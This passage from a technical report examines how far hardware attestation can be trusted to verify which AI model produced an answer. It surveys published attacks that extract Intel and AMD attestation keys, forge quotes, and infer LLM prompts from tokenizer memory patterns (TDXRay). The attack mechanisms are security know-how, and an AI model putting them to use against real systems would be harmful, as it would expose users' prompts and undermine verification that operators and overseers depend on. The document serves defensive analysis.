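Many customers will leave the checking to a service. Unmitigated Risk points out that if the cloud provider runs this service, the customer is still trusting the provider. Intel's Trust Authority is independent of the cloud provider, but a customer who uses it to check an Intel chip trusts Intel both to make the chip and to check it.

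### What researchers could see inside NVIDIA's GPUs

The belief that closed firmware behaves as documented is hard to test when there is little documentation. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, faced three obstacles when they studied the H100. NVIDIA had published no full specification, and its public material showed some of the GPU's security processors only as boxes in diagrams. Most of the relevant software was closed. The system was also complicated, because NVIDIA had added protection separately to several older ways of moving data.

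Gu and colleagues could not fully settle which of the GPU's internal processors produces its attestation reports. A 2023 conference talk named one processor, and NVIDIA's patents named another. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since customers have to trust both processors anyway.

The researchers could measure how much of the GPU the host can still see. A GPU has control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte range of register addresses from the host, four bytes at a time, for a total of about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned nonzero values. Public sources explain only a few registers, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the exposed ones were dangerous, and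 they asked NVIDIA to explain why it needs them.

They also identified six paths by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU. One carries the commands that a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop. The other five gave mixed results:

| Path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Memory transfers through the control processor | The time taken can reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when an error occurs, which the researchers consider low-risk |
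| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Part of a command queue is unprotected, though signatures may stop altered commands from running |
| Erasing of freed memory | The host can watch the erasing and tamper with the signal that it has finished |
| Ordinary computing through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The last row matters most for AI because model weights and user data travel by that path, and Gu and colleagues could only reason about how NVIDIA ought to protect them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the leaks they describe exposed a prompt, model weights or a signing key, which is mildly reassuring. But they tested one GPU at a time and could not test the protections for several GPUs working together, as large models require.

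### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel

Intel and AMD have let outsiders look much further inside. Google, which rents out machines with both companies' TEEs, has published three joint reviews:

| Review | Access | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's secure processor, 2022 | Source code and production chips | 19 issues |
| Intel TDX 1.0, 2023 | Source code before release | 10 vulnerabilities, and 5 areas to strengthen |
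| Intel TDX 1.5, 2026 | Source code and a machine that could run it | 5 vulnerabilities, and 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

The AMD review covered the Milan generation. Forshaw (2022) announced the results and wrote that the issues ranged from misused cryptography to memory corruption in the firmware, and that AMD had fixed them.

One of them shows how a small mistake can expose a secret. The firmware used a 20-kilobyte buffer for temporary data and did not clear it between commands. Because of a length-handling error, one command computed an authentication code over its own data plus 16 leftover bytes. Cohen and colleagues arranged for 15 of those bytes to be known and one to be secret, then tried the 256 possible values of the secret byte until one gave the right code. They then moved along by one byte and repeated this. The attack recovered the private memory of a protected virtual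 machine, and a variant leaked parts of a private key that identifies the platform. The bug was in a function for the older versions of SEV, which Milan's firmware still supports.

Google Project Zero (2023), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that Intel fixed all ten vulnerabilities found in a review of TDX 1.0 before the final products shipped. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to Popular Science, but there were limits on what they could examine. Intel also published the source code.

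Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to that code, largely so that a cloud company could move a running CVM to another server. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft listed at least six vulnerabilities in this version. Google then found five more, which Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*. One let a malicious hypervisor take over a CVM completely, and four could leak private memory of the TDX module. This time the flaws were in software that customers were already using. Intel has since fixed them, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

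In their review, Swidowski and colleagues left out the Quoting Enclave, which holds the key that signs TDX quotes. They could not review MCHECK, a program that checks whether the platform is set up correctly for TDX, because they did not have its source code. They describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed and complex. So even in a review that Intel supported, one of its closest partners had to trust part of the trusted computing base without inspecting it.

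Reviewers also miss flaws. In May 2026, four years after Google's report on Milan, Shen and Qin published a way to extract the root attestation seed from Milan chips using software alone.

### The makers' case

Chip makers argue that outside scrutiny is a reason to trust them. Valamehr (2026), who works on security research at Intel, writes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that no product can be absolutely secure, but that products become stronger when more people examine them. Intel reviews its designs before finalizing them, analyses the code, holds internal hacking events and invites partners such as Google to attack the resulting product. It also pays outsiders who report flaws through its bug bounty programme.

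The record supports much of this. Intel and AMD gave Google source code they could have withheld, fixed the flaws it found and let it publish the results. Google has a commercial interest in its customers' confidence in these chips, but its reports contain plenty of embarrassing detail. NVIDIA is in a weaker position because, although it has opened some of its drivers and its verification tools, Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the rest.

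Chip makers also argue that they have a reputation to protect. A company that sells processors worldwide has little to gain from helping one AI operator lie about one model, and would lose a great deal if anyone found out. This is good reason to doubt that a maker would casually sign false certificates. It is less persuasive for a single false certificate in an important case, because a verifier probably could not detect it. A maker's reputation also doesn't prevent someone from stealing its signing keys.

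Reputation can give a company a reason to play down bad news. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor. Intel (2024) replied that the attack needed physical access to chips without current protections, that it affected only a few older platforms and not TDX, and that the key was still encrypted. That encryption may not have protected the key for long. According to Unmitigated Risk, on 31 March 2026 Ermolov extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key, which encrypts other keys, from the same family of chips. Intel's other points still hold, and heise online judged the original finding irrelevant to current servers because it came from a discontinued low-cost Celeron.

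### Governments and trust across borders

The chip makers' arguments all depend on the makers being free to act in their own interest. A government could order a maker to certify a false key or sign altered firmware, and forbid it to tell anyone. Customers in the same country may accept that risk, but a rival government has little reason to.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no evidence of a back door. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a blog post that adding them would help hackers and damage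 trust in American technology.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm NVIDIA's denial that its chips have back doors, because so much of its firmware is closed. Even if the denial is entirely true, attestation still requires trust in the maker, which can forge a quote without a back door. It can sign a certificate for a key kept on a laptop, then use that key to sign quotes that appear to come from a genuine chip.

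Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have some way of verifying their location, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A location check would not by itself expose a prompt or forge an answer, but a foreign buyer may reasonably conclude that a government able to require that function could require others.

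In August 2025 the US government also agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The investment was meant to be passive, with no board seat or special right to information, so it should not give officials access to Intel's keys. It makes suspicion abroad more likely, but it probably changes little about what the government could do, since the government can use the law to pressure a company whether or not it owns shares.

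These doubts matter most when states want to check each other. If an American laboratory used Intel and NVIDIA chips to prove to a Chinese inspector which model it was running, the inspector would have to trust two companies under American law. An American inspector would face the same problem with chips made in China. One proposed solution is hardware that both sides can inspect.

### Two makers at once

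A signed answer from a large model usually depends on two chip makers, because NVIDIA's GPU protection needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an Intel or AMD processor. The CVM holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

An operator with a stolen Intel key can forge the quote that certifies the answer-signing key, then get a genuine report from a GPU it owns. NVIDIA's part of the evidence then passes every check, even if the GPU never ran the model.

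If the operator has a stolen NVIDIA key instead, it can connect a fake GPU to a genuine CVM. The approved checking code accepts the fake, sends it the weights and the prompt, and signs whatever answer comes back. The operator can read the prompt and choose the answer, even though Intel's part of the evidence is genuine.

Since either failure is enough, adding a second maker increases the risk. If each company had a 5% chance of a serious failure while a model was in service (an invented figure), and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

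$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

An operator could reduce its reliance on one CPU maker by running each request on both an Intel and an AMD machine and having the verifier compare the signed answers. A forger would then need to defeat both companies' protections. This would double the computation and work only if the two machines gave identical answers. Both machines would also normally still contain NVIDIA GPUs.

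## How have attackers extracted enclave secrets by software alone?

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used software alone to take secrets from TEEs or forge their quotes. Their software had the powers of a hostile operator, the attacker that a TEE is meant to resist. On Intel chips, they mostly read data that the processor had left in its internal storage. On AMD chips, the most damaging attacks took over or misled the secure processor, which signs the reports. The worst of these, from 2026, recovers the root seed of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, and whoever has that seed can forge reports for any firmware version.

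### Traces in the cache

A processor could run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But any data those instructions loaded into the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, stays there.

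Suppose some discarded instructions read a secret byte and use its value to choose which of 256 memory locations to fetch. If the byte is 83, location 83 is now in the cache. An attacker who times a read of each location finds that 255 take a few hundred processor cycles and one takes a few dozen. The number of the fast location is the value of the byte, and the attacker then repeats the process for the next byte.

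SGX encrypts an enclave's data in the memory modules, but the caches and buffers inside the processor hold it unencrypted. The operator also controls the operating system, so it can pause the enclave at a chosen moment and run its own code on the same core. The most valuable target is Intel's Quoting Enclave, which has the attestation key in its memory.

### Intel's attestation keys, 2018 to 2023

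In February 2018, researchers at Ohio State University published SgxPectre, which applied the newly disclosed Spectre flaw to SGX. A processor uses a program's earlier jumps to predict where it will jump next. Code outside an enclave could train this predictor so that the enclave briefly jumped to the wrong place in its own code, where the instructions loaded a secret and left a trace of it in the cache. The researchers extracted the Quoting Enclave's attestation key and the sealing key that encrypts its stored data. Intel released microcode that stops outside code from steering predictions inside an enclave, and changed its tools for building enclaves.

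Foreshadow followed in August 2018 and did not need useful instructions inside the enclave. The operating system can mark a page of memory as absent, which should make any read of it fail. Affected processors did reject the read, but first they speculatively passed on any matching data in the L1 cache, the one closest to the core. The attacker's own program could therefore read the enclave's data. The researchers extracted an attestation key and forged quotes with it. Intel's quotes used group signatures at the time, which hide which machine signed, so a verifier could not tell forged quotes from genuine ones.

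Intel's new microcode cleared the L1 cache whenever the processor left an enclave. This stopped the leak but did nothing about keys already stolen. To deal with stolen keys, Intel relied on the fact that an enclave's keys depend partly on the microcode's security version. After an update, the Quoting Enclave gets new keys, and Intel's service can report machines with the old version as out of date.

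SGAxe (2020) worked on machines with every available update. Van Schaik, Kwong, Genkin and Yarom got around the earlier fixes by pushing enclave data out of the L1 cache into another internal buffer and reading it there. The enclave did not have to be running, because the operating system could make the processor load its pages. The researchers recovered the sealing key, used it to decrypt the stored attestation key, and signed false quotes for a machine that Intel still considered trustworthy. Intel again issued microcode and replaced the keys.

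ÆPIC Leak (2022) read enclave data directly, without relying on speculative execution or timing. Software can read the settings of a processor's interrupt controller through a range of memory addresses. On affected chips, reading undefined parts of that range returned leftover data from a queue between two caches, which could include enclave data. The attack required administrator access, but SGX is designed to protect enclaves even from administrators. The researchers extracted attestation keys within seconds. Intel fixed the flaw with a microcode update.

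Downfall (2023), by Daniel Moghimi, exploited an instruction that gathers values from scattered memory locations. While speculating, affected processors could give later instructions old data that other programs had left in an internal buffer. The flaw also exposed enclaves, but Moghimi's best-known demonstrations stole encryption keys from ordinary programs rather than an attestation key. Intel's microcode fix stopped the processor from speculating with gathered data, and Intel warned that some workloads could run up to 50% slower.

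All five demonstrations used chips older than those that support TDX. But an SGX enclave also signs TDX quotes, so a comparable leak on a newer server would expose the key for both technologies.

### AMD: from a fixed key to altered programs

Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the fixed endorsement key from AMD's first-generation EPYC chips in 2019. AMD had already repaired the firmware bugs they used, but an operator could reinstall the old firmware and still extract the key. AMD could not prevent this on existing chips and did not introduce a remedy, the versioned key (VCEK), until SEV-SNP.

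CacheWarp (2023) changed what a protected program did rather than stealing its keys. While a confidential virtual machine (CVM) was paused, the hypervisor could run a processor instruction that empties the cache without saving recent changes to memory. This undid the CVM's latest writes. For example, a login program might set a variable to 0 for "allowed" and change it to 1 after a wrong password. If the hypervisor cancels that change, the program lets the attacker in. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers could use CacheWarp to break into CVMs and gain higher privileges inside them. AMD fixed it on Milan with microcode.

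The microcode signature flaw that Google reported in 2025 was more fundamental, since a malicious update could change how the processor executes instructions. AMD's signature check used a message authentication code instead of a proper hash function, and such a code is secure only while its key is secret. Many chips shared the same key, which was an example printed in a public standard. Anyone who knew the key could construct a different update with the same authentication code as a genuine one, so AMD's signature would be valid for both.

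Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* lists four affected server series, from Naples, the first, to Genoa. MiTAC Computing, a server maker, tells its customers that the remedy is new microcode and, on some machines, new SEV firmware so that attestation can account for the fix.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) described another way to alter a running CVM. Programs use an area of memory called the stack to store temporary values and the place to resume after a subroutine. AMD processors have a component that tracks the current position in the stack, and a hostile host could shift that position while the CVM ran. The host could then redirect the program and eventually run its own code inside the CVM. The attack affected every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD had released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and one of the researchers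 also advised turning off hyperthreading for CVMs that need strong integrity.

On the attacked machine, attacks such as CacheWarp and StackWarp are nearly as bad for signed answers as forgery. The chip correctly measures the approved program at launch, but the host then changes what the program does. The program may sign an answer that the model never gave, and the launch measurement will still look correct. The measurement can also miss code that runs. Shen and Qin describe earlier work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who hid code in the tables that a host supplies to describe its hardware. The CVM's kernel runs small programs from those tables, but the launch measurement does not cover them.

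### Fabricked and the start-up of SEV-SNP

AMD builds its server chips from several pieces of silicon. An interconnect called the Infinity Fabric carries data between the cores, the secure processor, the memory and devices such as graphics cards. The motherboard's start-up firmware (UEFI or BIOS) sets some of the routes. AMD treats this firmware as hostile in its threat model, so the secure processor is supposed to check the routing before turning on SEV-SNP.

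Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, found two gaps in that protection. The secure processor did not check that the routing was locked. When it wrote to memory, the interconnect applied the routing rules for devices before those for memory. A malicious host could therefore divert the secure processor's writes away from memory.

The researchers did this while the secure processor was filling in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The secure processor reported success, but the real table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there. The table also protects the pages that store it, so an attacker who controls its initial contents can leave those pages writable and then change the ownership of any other page.

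The researchers used this access to turn on debugging for a CVM that prohibited it. The setting is in an encrypted page, so they could not simply write the value they wanted. They could overwrite the encrypted block with something else, though, which scrambles the decrypted contents and has an even chance of switching the debugging bit on. The expected number of attempts is:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{k}{2^k} = 2$$

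In 1,006 trials the average was 1.97, and a successful attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The host could then ask the secure processor to decrypt or change any of the CVM's memory. If the host waits until after attestation, the customer already has a genuine report listing debugging as off.

Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation, again succeeding every time. They started an approved machine and copied its encrypted measurement, then started a malicious machine and overwrote its measurement with the copy. When the malicious machine requested a report, the secure processor signed one that described the approved software.

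This attack does not extract a key from the chip, which limits the damage. The forger needs a real AMD server with vulnerable firmware, and the attestation report shows that firmware's version. Once AMD releases a fix with a higher version number, a verifier can reject everything older. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum versions to require. It describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but it also lists fixes for the older Milan and Genoa chips, all released in November and December 2025. The researchers tested only a Zen 5 chip because they had no suitable motherboard for the older ones.

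AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10, which seems low. The score falls because the attacker needs administrative privileges, but a malicious operator always has those. AMD also counted no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read all of a confidential virtual machine's memory.

Fabricked was one of several attacks on this part of the design. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the same table during start-up, on all three generations with SEV-SNP. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, June 2026) made the secure processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory. The hypervisor could then forge the records that govern a CVM, and read and write inside it after it had passed attestation.

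*Mior* (2026), made public in November, diverted the secure processor's writes to a graphics card. The team chose a graphics card because it can return the values it receives, and they believe the secure processor reads those values back to check them. Start-up finished without errors even though part of the real table stayed blank. The debugging attack then succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, and the team also produced false attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Both attacks worked even when encrypted memory was hidden from the hypervisor, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop them.

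The team tested Mior on one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. Three attacks on the same start-up step in 13 months suggest that there may be more to find.

### The root seed of the Milan chips

Shen and Qin defeated Milan's versioned keys in two stages, which they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. They did it on an EPYC 7413 with software alone, whereas earlier researchers had needed to disturb the chip's power supply.

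**Running code on the secure processor.** When the chip starts, its permanent boot code loads the next program, the bootloader, and checks AMD's signature on it. Some early Milan bootloaders were encrypted, and the signature covered the encrypted version. An attacker could change the decryption key without altering the signed file, so the signature would remain valid even though the file decrypted to a different program. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to insufficient checking of the decrypted program. A separate authentication code protects the decryption key from tampering, but it depends on a secret shared by every Milan chip, so an attacker who extracts the secret from one chip can defeat this protection on all of them.

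A wrong key normally turns a program into random bits. The attacker can keep trying keys until the first few bits come out as desired, and controlling *n* bits takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. An instruction for the secure processor has 32 bits, so choosing one takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which Shen and Qin's search completed in a few minutes on average. Choosing two would take 4.3 billion times as long, or about 24,000 years if the first search took three minutes.

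One instruction is enough if it jumps to code that the attacker has already placed in memory. The boot code makes this possible because it copies the main bootloader into memory before checking the signature. If the check fails, it loads a recovery copy without erasing the rejected file, so any attack code in that file stays in memory. Shen and Qin used this to run their own bootloader, which still started the server normally.

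AMD responded to the flaw in 2021 by ending distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says the attack is impossible on firmware from then on. But nobody can change the permanent boot code, and Milan accepts old bootloaders, so an operator can go back to a vulnerable one. The VCEK's chain of hashes contained the attack, because it prevents an old bootloader from obtaining the seeds for newer versions.

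The root seed is stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can be burned from 0 to 1 but never changed back. After start-up, the hardware blocks all reads of these fuses until the power goes off, but it doesn't block attempts to burn them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this to steal the seed.

One attack uses an undocumented feature that replaces AMD's firmware-signing key. If certain fuses contain the hash of another public key, the boot code accepts firmware signed with that key instead of AMD's. Attackers burn the hash of their own key into these fuses and sign their own firmware as version 255, the highest possible. The boot code then releases the seeds for that version and, through the chain, for every version below it.

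The other recovers the seed one bit at a time. Suppose that a seed had only three bits, 1, 0 and 1:

| Fuse burned | Effect on the VCEK after a restart | Original bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | None, because the fuse was already burned | 1 |
| Second | The key changes | 0 |
| Third | None | 1 |

Extracting the real 256-bit seed needs 256 restarts, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each. By the end, every fuse in the seed is a 1, so the chip can no longer sign reports that match its certificate. But the attacker now has the original seed and can use it to forge reports on any computer. AMD had designed error correction and a checksum that would have interfered with this method, but left both switched off for the seed.

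With the root seed, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. Updating the firmware or requiring a minimum version, which protects a verifier from Fabricked, does not help because the attacker can claim to run any version. Each chip has its own seed, so the attacker has to break a particular chip, but a dishonest operator needs to break only one.

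Shen and Qin write that cloud providers' own signing keys, the VLEKs, reach the chip through a channel that relies on the VCEK. A provider's machines can share a VLEK, so breaking one Milan server might let an attacker sign for many others. The paper does not demonstrate this attack.

Shen and Qin reported the first stage to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April. On 29 April AMD answered that its expert did not believe any action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. That reason is inadequate because the 2021 fix left the old code-execution flaw usable and relied on versioned keys to make it harmless. BadFuse defeats those keys, so the old flaw is dangerous again.

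The full attack applies to EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage. Shen and Qin do not report whether the fuses on those chips can be burned as well. If they can, an attacker who found another way to run code on the secure processor could burn them. Shen has since reported one that affects Milan, Genoa and Turin, though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says it needs physical access. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips share Milan's boot flaw but have no VCEK to steal. For their owners, the danger is that someone installs malicious firmware before delivery.

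### Leaks of prompts, weights and keys

Other recent attacks only read data, which is enough to expose a private prompt. The best demonstration on a language model is TDXRay, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), which recovers prompts from CVMs protected by Intel TDX. The host monitors which parts of memory the CVM uses and infers the text from the pattern, without decrypting anything.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, the program that converts text into the numbers that a model processes. It looks up each word or part of a word in a large table, reading different places in memory for different words. The host can temporarily block the CVM's access to its memory pages and see which page the CVM tries to use next. The host can then check which 64-byte pieces of that page are in the cache. For an open model, the attacker has the same tokenizer and knows which word belongs to each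 path through the table, so seeing the path for "diabetes" reveals that the prompt contained that word.

Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, including credit card details, and found all three TDX processors they tested vulnerable. The tokenizer runs on the CPU before the model starts, so a GPU's protections don't stop the attack. In November 2025, they notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

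Intel and AMD both exclude side channels of this kind from their threat models. In response to *TDXRay*, AMD said the paper revealed no new vulnerability in its products and advised developers to write code whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Cryptographers already write signing software this way, so a careful operator's answer-signing key should be safer than its customers' prompts. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer on the same principle for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 entries, and report that the slowdown is acceptable because inference still takes most of the time.

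In 2024, before TDXRay, researchers at the University of Lübeck published TDXdown, another side-channel attack on TDX. TDX has a detector for single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a CVM after every instruction. The detector relied on elapsed time, so the researchers evaded it by slowing the processor. They also found a way to count a CVM's instructions and used it to recover signing keys from cryptographic software. Intel repaired the detector. Neither TDXdown nor TDXRay forged a quote.

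Researchers have extracted model weights from AMD's TEEs in laboratory tests. In their review of earlier work, Schlüter and colleagues cite HyperTheft, which recovered neural networks' weights, and CipherSteal, which recovered users' inputs. Both attacks relied on repeated ciphertext in older AMD chips, which newer chips can hide. Neither targeted a large language model.

A hypervisor can also move a CVM's encrypted pages, which makes the chip encrypt them again for the new address. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde compared the encrypted results with those for values they had chosen. This let them test guesses about the pages' contents and recover keys and passwords. Another attack, PowerHooK, obtained bytes of encryption keys from the processor's power readings. AMD considers it a new way to exploit known weaknesses, and points to a setting that restricts those readings.

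*SKYFALL*, released in the same week as Mior, is closer to the older attacks on Intel. AMD processors use a short hash of an address to predict where data is in the cache. When two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, made a CVM fail to start after the processor had loaded part of its saved state. The usual clean-up did not happen, so the hypervisor could read what remained.

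The Skyfall team recovered the contents of a confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the CVM to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would have to single-step the CVM to that point, which the team says is possible. A key that signs answers also passes through the registers, so the same method could expose it. AMD's microcode for Skyfall is dated 12 August 2026, and server makers were due to receive the platform firmware in November.

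### The record of software attacks

In the fourth column, "key taken" means the researchers extracted a key that can sign false quotes. "False measurement" means a genuine chip signed a report describing the wrong software.

| Year | Target | Kind of attack | Attestation forged? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Intel SGX (SgxPectre) | Misled branch prediction | Yes, key taken | Microcode and new enclave software |
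| 2018 | Intel SGX (Foreshadow) | Speculative read of the L1 cache | Yes, key taken | Microcode and new keys |
| 2019 | First-generation AMD SEV | Old firmware on the secure processor | Yes, key taken | None for those chips; versioned keys on later ones |
| 2020 | Intel SGX (SGAxe) | Speculative read of an internal buffer | Yes, key taken | Microcode and new keys |
| 2022 | Intel SGX (ÆPIC Leak) | Direct read of leftover data | Yes, key taken | Microcode |
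| 2023 | Intel SGX (Downfall) | Speculative read of vector data | Not shown | Microcode |
| 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP (CacheWarp) | Cancelled memory writes | No | Microcode |
| 2024 | Intel TDX (TDXdown) | Single-stepping and instruction counting | No | New TDX module for single-stepping |
| 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP (microcode flaw) | Malicious microcode | Not shown | Microcode, and SEV firmware on some machines |
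| 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP (Heracles) | Guesses tested on moved pages | No | Settings that forbid moving pages |
| 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP (RMPocalypse) | Corrupted ownership table | Yes, false measurement | Firmware |
| 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (StackWarp) | Shifted stack position | No | Microcode |
| 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (Fabricked) | Diverted writes on the interconnect | Yes, false measurement | Firmware |
| 2026 | AMD Milan (MilanLaunchy and BadFuse) | Root seed recovered from fuses | Yes, key taken for every version | None for the fuses |
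| 2026 | Intel TDX (TDXRay) | Prompts inferred from memory use | No | Redesigned tokenizers |
| 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (Skyfall) | Speculative read of saved registers | No | Microcode and platform firmware |
| 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (Mior) | Writes diverted to a graphics card | Yes, false measurement | SEV firmware; platform firmware planned for December |

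## What can an attacker with access to the hardware do?

An attacker who can open a server's case can obtain valid quotes for software that never ran, using parts that cost from under $10 to about $1,000. Researchers have shown this on Intel and AMD servers, including some that were fully updated. Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module that records or alters the traffic between them. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise, and AMD has said it plans no fix for two of them.

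### A voltage glitch on AMD's secure processor

The secure processor that signs AMD's attestation reports starts from permanent boot code. This code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with values fixed in the processor, and uses the key to check the firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the hash comparison by briefly lowering the processor's supply voltage while the boot code ran. The resulting error made the boot code accept their key instead of AMD's, so the secure processor ran any firmware they signed.

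The attacker must first find how long and how deep the voltage drop should be for a particular chip. After that, the attack runs automatically, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the boot code works. The equipment was a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. The attack succeeded on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the AMD generations with SEV at the time.

With their own firmware on the secure processor, the researchers could decrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. On Zen 3, whose server chips are code-named Milan, they obtained the seeds of the versioned key (VCEK), from which they could derive a valid key for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the extracted keys and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's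 servers.

An attacker could buy an AMD server, extract its keys at home, and use them on any computer to sign reports that appear to come from that server. The keys could also be used to pass off another machine as a safe destination when a customer's virtual machine moves between servers. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV could not adequately protect cloud data from insiders such as a rogue administrator. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement.

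Intel's processors were vulnerable to glitches too. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an attack called VoltPillager, in which Chen and colleagues tapped the wires between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator and sent false commands to disturb SGX enclaves.

Attackers have since found easier methods than glitching. Shen and Qin recovered the root seed on Milan in 2026 with software alone, and they note that attacks on a server's memory are also generally easier.

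### Equal ciphertexts and old ciphertexts

On current servers, SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt memory in such a way that the ciphertext *C* depends only on the key *K*, the physical address *a* and the data *P*:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

This is called deterministic encryption. Because the encryption includes the address, the same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext.

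Suppose a program writes four secret bits one after another to the same address, and an eavesdropper sees the ciphertexts X, Y, Y and X. The eavesdropper can't decrypt X or Y, but knows that the bits were either 0110 or 1001, so learning any one bit would reveal the other three.

The other weakness is that these servers do not guarantee freshness. Suppose a protected virtual machine writes the number 5 to an address and later replaces it with 6. An attacker who saved the ciphertext for 5 can put it back. Because the key and the address have not changed, the processor will decrypt it correctly, and the machine will continue with an outdated value.

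An authentication code on the ciphertext does not prevent this, because the attacker can save both the ciphertext for 5 and its code, then restore them later.

### Why early SGX was better protected

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, had neither weakness. Its memory protection gave each 64-byte block a version number *v* that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula for this kind of scheme:

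$$C = P \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(a \,\|\, v)$$

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, and AES is a standard cipher. Writing the same data again uses a new version number, so it produces a new ciphertext.

The version numbers were also in memory, so an attacker might have tried to restore an old version number together with the old data. SGX prevented this with a tree of counters. Each level of the tree protected the one below it, and the top level stayed inside the processor, where an interposer could not reach it. Old data with an old version number would not match the counters above.

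Intel gave up the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why. Customers had started to put whole applications into enclaves and needed far more protected memory. Every memory access could require extra reads from the tree, which slowed programs down, and the tree also took up memory that the server's owner had to pay for.

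According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel wanted to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. In Intel's old design, each extra level of the tree multiplied the memory it could protect by eight. By a rough calculation, the tree would need four more levels, because three would give a factor of only 512. In the worst case, a single access would then require four more reads than before. With 8 bytes of version number for every 64 bytes of data, the version numbers for 1 terabyte would also occupy 128 gigabytes.

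Without the tree, only a small delay for encryption remained. According to a table by Johnson and colleagues at Intel, the new design still protected enclaves against hostile software, but it had no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with access to the hardware. It kept data confidential from such an attacker only if they saw each ciphertext once and could not watch the data change. Intel published both weaknesses four years before the interposer attacks of 2025. *SecScale* (2024) says server SGX provides integrity through authentication codes, but according to Intel's table, it does not do so against physical attackers.

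The tree had also guarded against aliases, which occur when two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Hostile software can use an alias to reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. Intel replaced this part of the tree with two defences:

- The memory stores a spare bit with each block to mark whether the block is protected. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software wrote, the processor disables SGX.
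- Trusted firmware checks at startup that no two addresses inside the protected region lead to the same cell. Johnson and colleagues concede that no hardware could detect such aliases while the server is running.

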